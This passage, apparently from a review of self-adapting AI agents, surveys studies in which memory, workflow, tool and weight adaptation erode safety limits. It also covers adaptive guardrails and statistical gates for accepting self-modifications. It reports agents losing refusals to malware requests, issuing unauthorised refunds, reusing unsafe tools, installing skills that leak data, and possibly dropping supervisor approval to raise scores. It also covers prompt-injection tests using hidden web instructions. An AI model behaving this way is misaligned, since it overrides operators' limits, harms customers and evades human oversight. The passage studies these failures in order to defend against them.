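Some agents have kept nearly all their old abilities. In one sequence of the DeepMind and Mila study, GEPA adapted an agent to science experiments, then to software requests, and then to databases. It added new sections to the agent's prompt and left the six sections on experiments unchanged, and the agent's scores on earlier work did not fall. But GEPA does not guarantee this. In another sequence, it condensed seven sections on databases into one, and the gain on one of the databases disappeared.

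*Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a set of old cases and rejects any update that breaks more of them than a fixed limit allows. In a simulated household with six kinds of chore, an agent with a limit of zero raised its average success rate from 47.1% to 61.7% and lost 2.6 points on earlier chores. Without the limit, it reached 63.0% but lost 10.9 points.

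They also varied the limit on a sequence of four reasoning tasks, with 80 old cases from each earlier task:

| Old cases an update may break | Final average score | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22 |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00 |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45 |

A limit of one gave the best final score. The strictest rule blocked some useful updates, while looser ones allowed too much damage, which illustrates the stability-plasticity dilemma. When tasks conflict less, a strict limit can do more harm than good. With a newer model on the same four tasks, the agent lost only 0.4 points to forgetting without a limit and scored 76.1%, compared with 70.7% with a limit of zero.

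On a sequence of four image tasks, two simpler memory methods had no measured forgetting, and both raised the average score by about 18 points. This is the closest of these results to adaptation without loss, but the forgetting measure counts only declines from an agent's best score on earlier tasks in the sequence. It therefore excludes the drop on the last task, answering questions about pictures. The model scored 85.5 on that task before any adaptation, and the agents scored between 77.6 and 79.8 afterward.

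## Do safe habits and limits survive adaptation?

Adaptation can weaken an agent's limits even if its abilities survive. Some limits come from training, which teaches most language models to refuse requests such as those for malware. Operators add other limits. Ability tests usually don't cover either kind.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provided the first systematic evidence on whether such limits survive adaptation. They let agents change their memory, workflow, tools or weights, and measured unsafe behaviour in each case. The models they tested are now more than a year old, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

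### Memory: fewer refusals and more refunds

The largest drop in refusals occurred in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them. It fully complied with 20.6%, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor fully complied with the remaining quarter. Over the same period, the share of software problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%.

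However, the comparison changed more than the memory. The new prompt also included an instruction to use the agent's past successes to complete the current task, while the old prompt only described the agent as a helpful coding assistant. That instruction, or the length of the added text, may explain part of the drop.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 scenarios by hand, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave an agent three successful and three failed past cases, followed by a new request. In one customer service scenario, refunds had earned high ratings and explanations had earned low ones. A customer then asked only what the exchange policy was, and the agent issued a refund.

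None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without the memory. With it, the number of unsafe answers in one run ranged from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model judged the answers, and human judges disagreed with it on at most two cases per model. Some models still answered safely when the stakes were high. When a user had a gunshot wound, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing, but Claude Sonnet 4 said to call an ambulance, even though such advice had low ratings in its memory.

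These cases show that models follow a biased record, but not how often ordinary work produces one. Shao and colleagues simulated a service agent that built up its own memory over 100 rounds while other model-driven agents played the customers. They tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed, so a test at round 50 would have given an operator no warning. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had refunded one unreasonable request and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

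This was a small simulation, and its feedback may have been unusually bad. According to instructions in the paper's appendix, one evaluator was to give a high score only if a sales agent lied about a drone.

### Workflow: a step that prefers detail

The AFlow method searches for better arrangements of an agent's steps. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on ordinary programming exercises, starting with a workflow in which the model Qwen2.5-72B wrote one answer. In the best workflow, the model made three attempts and a further step chose among them. Accuracy on the exercises rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On the malware requests, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

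The new workflow looks harmless. Shao and colleagues traced the change to the step that chooses among answers, which favored more detailed ones. In one case, that step chose a program that would contact an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

A refusal contains less detail than almost any other answer. Suppose each attempt has an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the choosing step returns a refusal only if all three attempts refuse. The refusal rate is then

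$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Three attempts by the same model are not really independent, so something else probably contributed. Still, the calculation shows how a sensible way of improving answers can remove most refusals.

### Tools: safe for one task, unsafe for the next

To test the tools that agents write, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool during a harmless task and reuse it in a similar but riskier one. For example, it first unpacked an ordinary archive, then one that might contain a file path crafted to overwrite a system file.

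Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. The 76% cited in the paper's introduction is the figure for the worst model, GPT-4o. The tool itself was faulty in 34.5% of cases. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check. The experiment did not measure how often agents would have made the same mistakes with newly written code, so it does not show that storing tools made the agents less safe.

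In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify patients.

In another test, on agents that take tools from the internet, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular open-source projects to produce 371 test samples. The highest refusal rate among six models was only 7.3%. The test measures resistance to an attack, so the result is not evidence of misevolution in the strict sense.

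### Weights: gradual loss from harmless training

In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Shao and colleagues gave 400 harmful requests to four models trained this way and found that the share of safe responses had fallen by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. In the two models specialised in code, the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. When they repeated the training and tested at intervals, safety declined gradually, whereas the service agent had changed suddenly.

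The self-written coding problems contained nothing harmful, but training on them was enough to weaken safety. Shao and colleagues trained one of the original models to imitate the correct solutions, without the trial and error of Absolute Zero, and its share of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.25%. With Absolute Zero, the share fell to 63.5%. However, these models already had weak limits, answering about a third of the harmful requests unsafely before any self-training.

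SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, also changed its weights by practising. Its rate of unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Before training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers on social media, but afterwards it did so. Greater skill probably explains part of the rise, since an agent can only do harm with a program it is able to operate, and SEAgent's success rate in a word processor went from 4.4% to 31.8%.

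### Why misevolution needs no attacker

A self-adapting agent keeps changes that help it succeed at its task. It therefore tends to lose safe habits that lower its measured score, as refusing an unjustified refund can, and it can also lose safe habits that have no effect on the score. For example, the programming exercises used to guide AFlow contained no requests that the agent should refuse, so a workflow that never refused could still get full marks.

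Such a loss can also become permanent. Lin and colleagues describe a "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the library through all later versions.

Memory can also weaken limits because an agent's experience consists mostly of examples of completing tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models. The agents gathered memories only from harmless web and household tasks and then faced harmful ones. All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks on all three safety tests. In a web-browsing test, the share of harmful tasks carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

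In this experiment, Zhao and colleagues included a control that the coding experiment lacked, replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful browsing tasks with these instructions and 51% with memories that it collected as it worked, so the content of the memories mattered rather than their length. Retrieving more memories at once made behaviour worse, and none of the agents returned to its original level of safety as it gained experience.

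Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the agent had learned a procedure on harmless tasks and then applied it to a harmful one. In the household tests, however, 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model, occurred because the agent had been failing at the task until the memory gave it the correct output format.

### How far the remedies worked

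Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these changes. They gave the self-trained model extra safety training on 1,000 pairs of answers. They told agents with memories to treat them as "for reference only" and to decide independently. They also added an instruction to avoid unsafe answers to AFlow's selection step.

| What changed | Measure | Before adaptation | After | With remedy | Share of loss recovered |
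|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (one Absolute Zero model) | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory (coding agent) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory (40 written cases) | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

None of the remedies restored the starting level. Safety training came closest, but it had the smallest loss to repair, and the improvement was 13 responses out of 400. With the instruction about memories, the coding agent still solved as many software problems as before. The drawback of the workflow remedy is that someone must first find the step that causes the harm, and the next round of adaptation may create a different one.

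Shao and colleagues recommend scanning agent-written tools before storing them and judging them again before reuse, but they did not test this. An instruction to check downloaded code for danger raised one model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%.

Another option is to store refusals as well as successes. Zhao and colleagues added memories of an agent refusing harmful tasks, which largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour. But the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. The shop would face the same problem if its agent remembered many rejected refund claims and began to reject valid ones.

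### From observation to permission

The central claim of the October 2026 safety survey by Chen and colleagues is that harmless information can become unsafe when reuse gives it more persistence, authority or scope than it had when it was valid. Persistence is how long the information lasts, authority is what it can make the system do, and scope is the range of cases it affects.

Chen and colleagues describe how an observation becomes evidence, then an instruction, then workflow policy and finally authority to use a tool. Suppose the courier's tracking page fails one morning, and a supervisor lets the shop's agent refund a lost parcel without checking it.

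| Role | What happens in the shop | What has grown |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent notes: "Tracking page down today. Supervisor approved this refund without it." | Nothing; the note is true and concerns one case |
| Evidence | A week later, the agent retrieves the note when another parcel is late | Persistence: the note has outlasted the fault |
| Instruction | A memory clean-up turns it into "If tracking shows nothing, refund anyway" | Authority and scope: a description has become advice for every customer |
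| Workflow policy | The agent removes the tracking check from its routine for late parcels | Authority and scope: the check no longer runs, even when the page works |
| Tool authority | The agent writes a refund tool that needs no tracking number | Authority: anything that calls the tool can now pay out unchecked |

A filter for harmful text would find nothing wrong in any row. The supervisor gave permission for one refund on one morning, and no one gave permission for the rest. Deleting the original note at the end would not help either, because the routine and the tool would remain.

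Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store an item from what they call activation authority, which is permission for that item to influence a later decision. The shop can keep a customer's message on file without letting the agent treat it as an instruction.

Chen and colleagues base the claim on a review of 683 papers and ran no experiment of their own. It fits the simulated service agent well, since one rewarded refund became a general policy. It explains the results of Zhao and colleagues less completely, because their agents' memories did harm without becoming rules or permissions. The presence of the memories alone made the agents readier to act. The account is also hard to apply to weights, because training mixes all the examples together and nobody can follow a single one. Chen and colleagues present it as a possible mechanism and do not claim that usefulness and safety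 must conflict.

### Results on newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. Several of them also worked on the original study, much of which was done at their own institution, Shanghai AI Laboratory, so this is not an independent check. They again used 40 cases with prepared memories. The table gives the share of unsafe answers without and with the memory for four of the models.

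| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% → 90% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 20% |
| Grok 4 | 40% → 70% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

All the models except Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much less safe, so being newer did not in itself protect a model. Claude resisted the misleading record, but it reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases, and harmless memories weakened its safety in the browsing test by Zhao and colleagues. Resistance to one kind of change is therefore weak evidence of resistance to others.

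Warnings in the prompt had inconsistent effects. With them, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in service. In two other models, the rate in sales rose from 80% to 100%. Each field had only about ten cases, so that rise is a difference of only two answers. All 11 models date from before February 2026, so the results do not cover the strongest current models.

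In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, adaptation slightly improved safety. Agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave one rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The attack success rate fell from 53% to 33% for the weakest model and from 23% to 13% for another. One fewer attack succeeded against each of the other two.

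The agents' reading probably explains this, since about a third of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. The result rests on only one rewritten file, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits the other evidence that agents became readier to act after experience full of completed tasks and more careful after experience full of warnings. Agents that began with strict security instructions mostly left their file unchanged.

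### Guardrails that adapt with the agent

If limits weaken because nobody measures them, one response is to measure them and let the guardrails adapt too. A guardrail is a check or rule outside the task model that restricts what the agent does.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested guardrails for skills. Their experiment began with malicious requests, so it lies between misevolution and an attack. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All of them saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a new session with only harmless requests.

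Mao and colleagues' guardrail, SafeEvolve, works when the agent writes a skill and again when it reuses one. When the agent writes a skill, one component scores the risk and marks the unsafe passages, and another deletes or narrows them. The second component isn't allowed to add text, which limits the damage it can do. When the agent reuses skills, the system ranks them by usefulness minus risk and retires those that keep appearing in harmful outcomes. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks. The repairs sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed, so the researchers made a second version that first tries out a repaired skill on harmless tasks. It prevented nearly as much harm and lowered success on ordinary work by at most 1.3 points.

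*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a guardrail that revises its safety instructions, memories, skills and permissions after each task, and occasionally retrains a small model that judges risky actions. Over 1,024 tasks, many of them involving attacks, 28.4% ended unsafely with a fixed version of the system and 14.0% with the adapting one. The success rate rose from 43.8% to 76.1%, so the agent did not become safer by refusing more work. Without retraining the judge, the unsafe rate still fell to 18.0%, so most of the safety gain came from the written revisions.

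Two features of the experiment made the problem easier. The benchmark gave the system feedback after each task on whether the outcome had been unsafe, which a shop would often not discover for weeks, if at all. The task model also stayed fixed. The result shows that a guardrail can learn to protect a stable agent, but the experiment did not test whether it could keep up with an agent that is also changing.

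A guardrail that adapts can also misevolve. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes small programs to detect new dangers and reuses them later. On average, more than 20% of the new programs had security flaws. A separate auditing agent cut the share sharply, in one group from 44.8% to 8.2%, but some flaws remained. A language model did the grading.

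All three guardrails rely on something the adapting agent does not control, such as a separate critic, a benchmark result or an auditor. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) notes the same dependence in another safety system, which learns from a teacher chosen before adaptation begins. The survey treats it as an open question whether an agent could preserve its limits without human input into its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

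## Can every change be tested before it is kept?

The Gödel machine applies the strictest possible test to a change, requiring a proof that it helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the program's code and a proof that making the rewrite now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the program carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone would allow the program to keep searching and perhaps find a better rewrite, so the proof must also show that waiting is not worthwhile.

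The Gödel machine's proofs start from axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and the ways its environment may respond. For the online shop's customer-service agent, these axioms would have to cover how customers may react to any message, and nobody can write that down. Even with such axioms, the machine must skip every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove with the time and memory it has.

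Practical systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, use tests instead of proofs. Testing needs no theory of customers, but the result depends on chance and on the choice of tasks.

### A gate that replays old sessions

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that write their own rules of behaviour. An evaluation program scores the agent's work after every turn. If the scores stay low or fall well below their peak, and a closer check finds a faulty step, the program saves the session as a failure case and notifies the agent. The agent can then examine the record and write a rule to prevent the failure from recurring.

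The new rule applies provisionally while an outside process tests it. The agent cannot edit this process, the scores or the saved cases, since otherwise it could approve its own rules. The process reruns up to three failure cases and up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions where some aspect of the work scored well. It then scores the reruns on measures such as task completion and correct use of tools. If $\Delta_j(s)$ is the change in score $j$ on session $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule must meet two conditions:

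$$\Delta_{\text{target}}(s) \ge 0.05 \ \text{ for at least one failure case}$$

$$\Delta_j(s) > -0.05 \ \text{ for every rerun session and every score}$$

The second condition takes priority, so a single drop of 0.05 rejects the rule, however well it fixes the problem it was written for. Suppose the shop's agent writes a rule to check the courier's tracking page before answering. The rule may fix its answers about late parcels, but a protected case about shoe sizes would show that the agent now asks every customer for a tracking number.

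Some sessions cannot be rerun, for example because it would mean rebuilding a whole computer environment. For these sessions, the process checks the next three sessions instead and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes clearly rarer. This "forward trial" uses no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage elsewhere.

Tayebati and colleagues tested the system with four models on office applications, command-line work and customer service. Replay accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 had not repaired their target, and 211 (55%) had repaired it but damaged something that worked. A gate that checked only the target would have accepted 631 rules, a third of which caused measured damage.

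That third is only a rough estimate. With at most two protected cases per decision, the gate must have missed some damage. It must also have rejected some harmless rules, because agents' results vary and it reran each session only once. Four scores on five sessions make 20 comparisons. If each had an independent 3% chance of showing a drop of 0.05 through random variation, 46% of harmless rules would fail. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

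Also, only about a third of the 2,306 rules the agents proposed were accepted or rejected through replay. The rest were decided through forward trials, so most of the rules the agents kept had never been tested on a protected case.

The agents' average scores were higher with the system than without it in all 16 paired runs, but only two of the 95% intervals excluded zero. In the larger of these two runs, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Gains in all 16 runs would be very unlikely if the system had no effect, so it probably does produce a small gain. The gate may not be the cause, however, because no run kept the agents' rules without testing them first. The whole system raised costs by 72% and made the work take 1.7 to 7 times as long.

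### Testing in batches and testing deletions

Testing several changes together takes fewer test runs than testing each one separately. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate model repairs the harness code after failures. Each time these repairs have solved a set number of tasks, the system runs the harness on held-out tasks, whose results the repairing model never uses. If the success rate is lower than at the last accepted check, the system undoes every change made since then and returns its training records and its place in the task list to their state at that check.

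A batch check can catch changes that do harm only in combination, but a rollback also discards the good repairs in the batch. Because this check compares total success, a batch that breaks one held-out task can still pass if it fixes another. HarnessX, another system that edits its own harness, rejects changes that break tasks it has already solved. Li and colleagues found that final success was lower without the rollback gate.

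These gates test what an agent adds. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, also tests what to delete. Cortex is a tool for Claude Code and manages two kinds of text: skills, which the agent chooses to open, and rules, which load automatically with certain files. To test a new item, the agent attempts each saved task three times with it and three times without it. Cortex keeps the item if it meets these conditions:

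- It wins at least two more runs than it loses.
- No task loses more than one run, and a task that never failed before loses none. Cortex repeats the test before it rejects an item on this ground alone.
- The agent used the item at least once.

Before deleting an item, Cortex runs the same comparison in reverse, and it removes the item only if nothing measurable gets worse. If the item was never used during the test, Cortex labels it "unmeasured" and keeps it, because advice for a situation that arises twice a year would look useless in most tests.

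Giampieri tested Cortex on a small code repository with unusual conventions. The skills and rules Cortex had built raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate by 55 percentage points on new tasks that involved those conventions. One of the four sets of skills and rules raised Haiku's pass rate by 66.7 points but added only 5.6 points for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, which already followed most of the conventions. A change of model is therefore a good time to remove skills and rules that are no longer needed.

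Cortex did less well when Giampieri gave it items whose value he already knew. It kept only two of four good additions. When pruning, it was right about six of eight items, but about only two of the four he had planted as a test. It kept one useless skill because two tasks passed less often without it, but that difference must have been chance, since the agent never opened the skill during the test.

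### Small losses need many runs

Giampieri also measured the same harness twice on the same tasks, and the two pass rates differed by 3.3 points. To distinguish a real loss from such noise, a tester needs enough runs. If the success rate falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number needed for each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it is real.

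| Fall in success rate | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | About 80 |
| 80% to 70% | About 290 |
| 80% to 75% | About 1,090 |
| 80% to 79% | About 25,600 |

One of Cortex's tests ran 26 tasks three times each, or 78 runs per version. By this formula, that is only enough to detect a fall of about 20 percentage points in the overall pass rate. To detect a fall of five points, a shop that gets a hundred complaints a day would need eleven days of complaints for each version. Problems in rare cases are even harder to detect, as the selector's poor choice for brain fog in the Pythia study showed.

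Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because easy and hard tasks then affect both equally. Suppose 10% of all tasks are solved only by the old version and 5% only by the new one. The net loss is again five points, but about 470 tasks are enough to detect it.

Small losses can also add up. If ten changes each lower the agent's score by one point, no test of practical size will catch any of them, but together they lower it from 80% to 70%. A gate that allows a small loss at every step can let the same thing happen. This is called "bio-creep" in earlier work on updates to medical software, which Wu, Yin and colleagues cite in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025). The operator can detect the combined loss by comparing today's agent with a copy saved before the first change, using about 290 runs of each.

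### Reusing one test set

Gates usually test one candidate after another on the same cases, because new cases with known answers take a lot of work to produce. Suppose 30 candidates all have a true success rate of 80%, and a gate tests each on the same 100 tasks. If their scores vary independently, the best will score about 88% on average. An agent that keeps that candidate will appear to have improved by eight points, although its true success rate is still 80%.

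The problem gets worse when earlier results guide later candidates. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a test set gives a fair estimate only for a candidate chosen independently of it. Each result reveals something about the cases in the set, so the next candidate can be fitted to those cases even if nobody intends it. This may be why some harness searches raised scores on their practice tasks but not on new ones.

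Their remedy is a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. Developers can use a practice set freely, but only a program can access the holdout, a second set kept for checking. The program compares a candidate's results on the two sets. If the results are close, it confirms this without giving a number. If they differ, it returns a score with random noise added. Because the program reveals so little about the holdout, the holdout can stay valid for a very large number of checks.

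The program can report a difference only a limited number of times, because each such report reveals some information about the data. In the proof, this limit grows at most with the square of the number of cases. Once the program reaches the limit, the developer needs new data.

Most gates for agents reveal far more about the cases they test on. The system of Tayebati and colleagues adds a rule in response to failures, then uses those same failures as part of the test for keeping it. This makes it easy to check whether the rule fixes those failures, but fixing them is weak evidence that it will help with similar cases.

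### Tests that can stop at any time

Repeated testing also lets bad changes through by chance. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, about five out of a hundred will pass. The common "greedy" rule, which keeps any change that raises the score, has a much higher error rate. According to *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), an agent with this rule "effectively *p-hacks itself*", like a researcher who tries analyses until one looks significant.

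ZayxShawn let small models revise their own prompts and tested the changes on the same 40 problems in every round. When there was no real improvement to find, the greedy rule for keeping changes still accepted 13 to 21 per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of the accepted changes turned out not to be improvements, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

PACE replaces the greedy rule with a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each problem and can stop early. It works like a betting game. Both versions attempt the same problem, and the test ignores the result if both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake $E = 1$ and bets half of it on the new version each time:

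$$E \leftarrow 1.5\,E \ \text{ if the new version wins}, \qquad E \leftarrow 0.5\,E \ \text{ if it loses}$$

The agent keeps the change if $E$ reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the game is at best fair, so the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the tester stops. An ordinary test lacks this guarantee, because checking it repeatedly and stopping when the result looks good raises the error rate.

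PACE accepts a change after eight wins in a row, since each win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. With one loss, it takes ten wins. Small improvements often fail the test, because the stake tends to shrink if the new version wins fewer than about 63% of the problems on which the old and new versions differ. When ZayxShawn hid one large improvement among useless changes, PACE accepted only that one and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule.

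The 5% limit applies to each decision separately. Wu and colleagues limit errors over the system's whole life. Their Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with statistical evidence and gives the $k$-th test an error allowance of, for example,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

These allowances add up to 5% over any number of tests, so the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5%. But each test is stricter than the last. With betting tests, the stake must reach 40 to pass the first test, 2,200 to pass the tenth and 202,000 to pass the hundredth.

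In a simulated task with known answers, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one bad change when each change was checked only briefly. With SGM, none of 2,000 runs did, and the final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the brief check, but SGM needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A fixed 5% limit on each test did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations than SGM. In four other simulations, SGM ended with lower performance than the fixed limit because it rejected more of the useful changes.

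*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, November 2026) compares these gates. The paper's own method, TRUST, limits the share of accepted changes that are seriously harmful, a less strict goal than preventing all of them. It also requires stronger evidence when a test case has been used before. The researchers ran each gate five times, for 30 rounds each time, with two models and three sets of tasks.

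| Gate | Average final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Average largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0 | None accepted | 0 |

The two versions of SGM accepted three changes in all their runs combined. The greedy gate ended only 1.2 points below TRUST, although nearly half the changes it accepted were not improvements, and it beat TRUST in two of the six settings. The stronger argument for TRUST is that its agents hardly ever got worse during the runs. TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It covers only losses of 10 points or more, and allows up to 30% of accepted changes to cause them.

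A cautious gate can also block all further progress once an agent performs well. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a gate that requires the gain on failed tasks to outweigh the largest permitted loss on the others. If the agent fails a share $Z$ of tasks, and its performance on the rest may change by an average of $\delta$, the gain across all tasks must exceed $(1-Z)\delta$.

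When the failure rate $Z$ is 20% and $\delta = 0.05$, the gain must exceed four percentage points, so the agent must repair more than a fifth of its failures. When $Z$ is 4%, the gain must exceed 4.8 points, but repairing every failure would add only four. No change can therefore pass this gate once the success rate exceeds about 95%, and measurement error lowers that limit. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest permitted loss, can raise the limit.

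### Changes that fail together

Changes can each pass a sound test and still do harm in combination, like the two skills that could together refund a customer twice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. One update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another stores the details of a bank account. An existing rule gives the group access to stored accounts. Either update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

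Zhang and colleagues combined updates to an agent's memory, instructions, skills and tools, using only updates that were safe and useful on their own. They found 43 pairs that were unsafe together. The rate ranged from 22 of 157 pairs in a banking test to 19 of 1,243 in a broader one. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe even though every pair within them was safe. All these results come from one model, Qwen3-32B.

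A gate that tests each new change on top of all earlier ones does run such combinations, but it catches the failure only if a test case uses the parts together. Testing every combination is even less practical than testing every pair of skills. With 100 items each in memory, instructions and tools, there are 1.03 million ways to combine items from two or three of these parts, and one new item adds another 10,200. Zhang and colleagues instead check combinations just before the agent acts on them. This left at most 1.27% of combinations unsafe and required checks on 20% to 34% of actions.

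Quality can decline gradually too. In one of the runs by Tayebati and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna did 168 office tasks while the number of its active rules grew from 13 to 70. It scored 0.017 higher than the same model without rules in the first quarter of the tasks, but 0.016 lower in the last quarter, even though every rule had passed the gate. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the extra text may have distracted the model. This decline is not inevitable, since GPT-5.6 Terra kept its advantage on the same tasks while its rules grew from 10 to 47.

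The system had a second check, which reran all saved cases under the full set of rules, but it was poorly suited to detecting this decline. It covered only sessions that had once gone wrong and looked for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, while Luna's loss was small and spread over many tasks.

Retesting everything also takes more computation as the agent learns. Suppose the shop's agent makes one change a day, each change adds one saved case, and every change triggers a rerun of all the cases. That takes 66,795 reruns in the first year, even with one run per case. Retesting once a week would reduce this to about 9,600, but a harmful combination could then stay in use for up to a week.

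### Behaviour missing from the tests

More runs reduce errors due to chance but do not cover situations the tests leave out. Even a large random sample can miss rare behaviour. If 1,090 test complaints lead to no wrongful refunds, the true rate could still be nearly 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a shop with a hundred complaints a day, that rate would mean about two wrongful refunds a week.

A test can also include a harmful change but give it little or no chance to do harm. Giampieri planted two harmful skills and three harmful rules, and Cortex kept none of them. But the agent never opened the skills, and the rules loaded on tasks that mostly failed without them, so there were few successes for the rules to prevent. One rule did break a task that would otherwise have succeeded, and Cortex still reached no verdict.

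The choice of scores matters as much as the choice of cases. If the shop's agent stops asking the supervisor about large refunds, a gate will catch the change only if some saved case involves a large refund and some score falls when the approval is missing. Tayebati and colleagues scored how reliably their agents completed tasks, so their gate could have passed a rule that improved completion by skipping a request for permission.

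A Gödel machine would have the same weakness, because its proofs concern only the reward described in its axioms. If that reward were customer ratings, the machine might correctly prove that dropping the supervisor's check would raise them, and then drop it.

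## Can modular and composable design contain the effects of a change?

Retesting the whole agent after every change takes more effort as the agent learns, so a design in which most changes need only a local check would save a lot of work. A system is *modular* if it consists of parts with stated interfaces, meaning that its designers have written down what each part receives and returns. It is *composable* if people can combine and replace the parts under fixed rules, and *self-adaptive* if it replaces them itself.

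Modular design can let an agent change one part without retesting the rest, but only if that part keeps to its interface and the interface covers everything the other parts rely on. Suppose the online shop's customer-service agent has one part that looks up delivery dates and another that writes replies. The agent installs a faster lookup and checks only that it returns dates in the right format. If the old lookup returned confirmed dates and the new one returns estimates, the new one will pass the check, but the agent will tell some customers that their parcels have arrived when they haven't.

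### HarnessX: typed parts at eight points

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) tests this hope in detail. Its system builds a harness out of "processors", small programs that each receive an event, such as a proposed tool call, and pass on an event of the same type. A processor can leave the event unchanged, alter it, split it into several, block it or stop the run. Because the input and output types match, the system can insert or remove a processor without breaking the chain around it.

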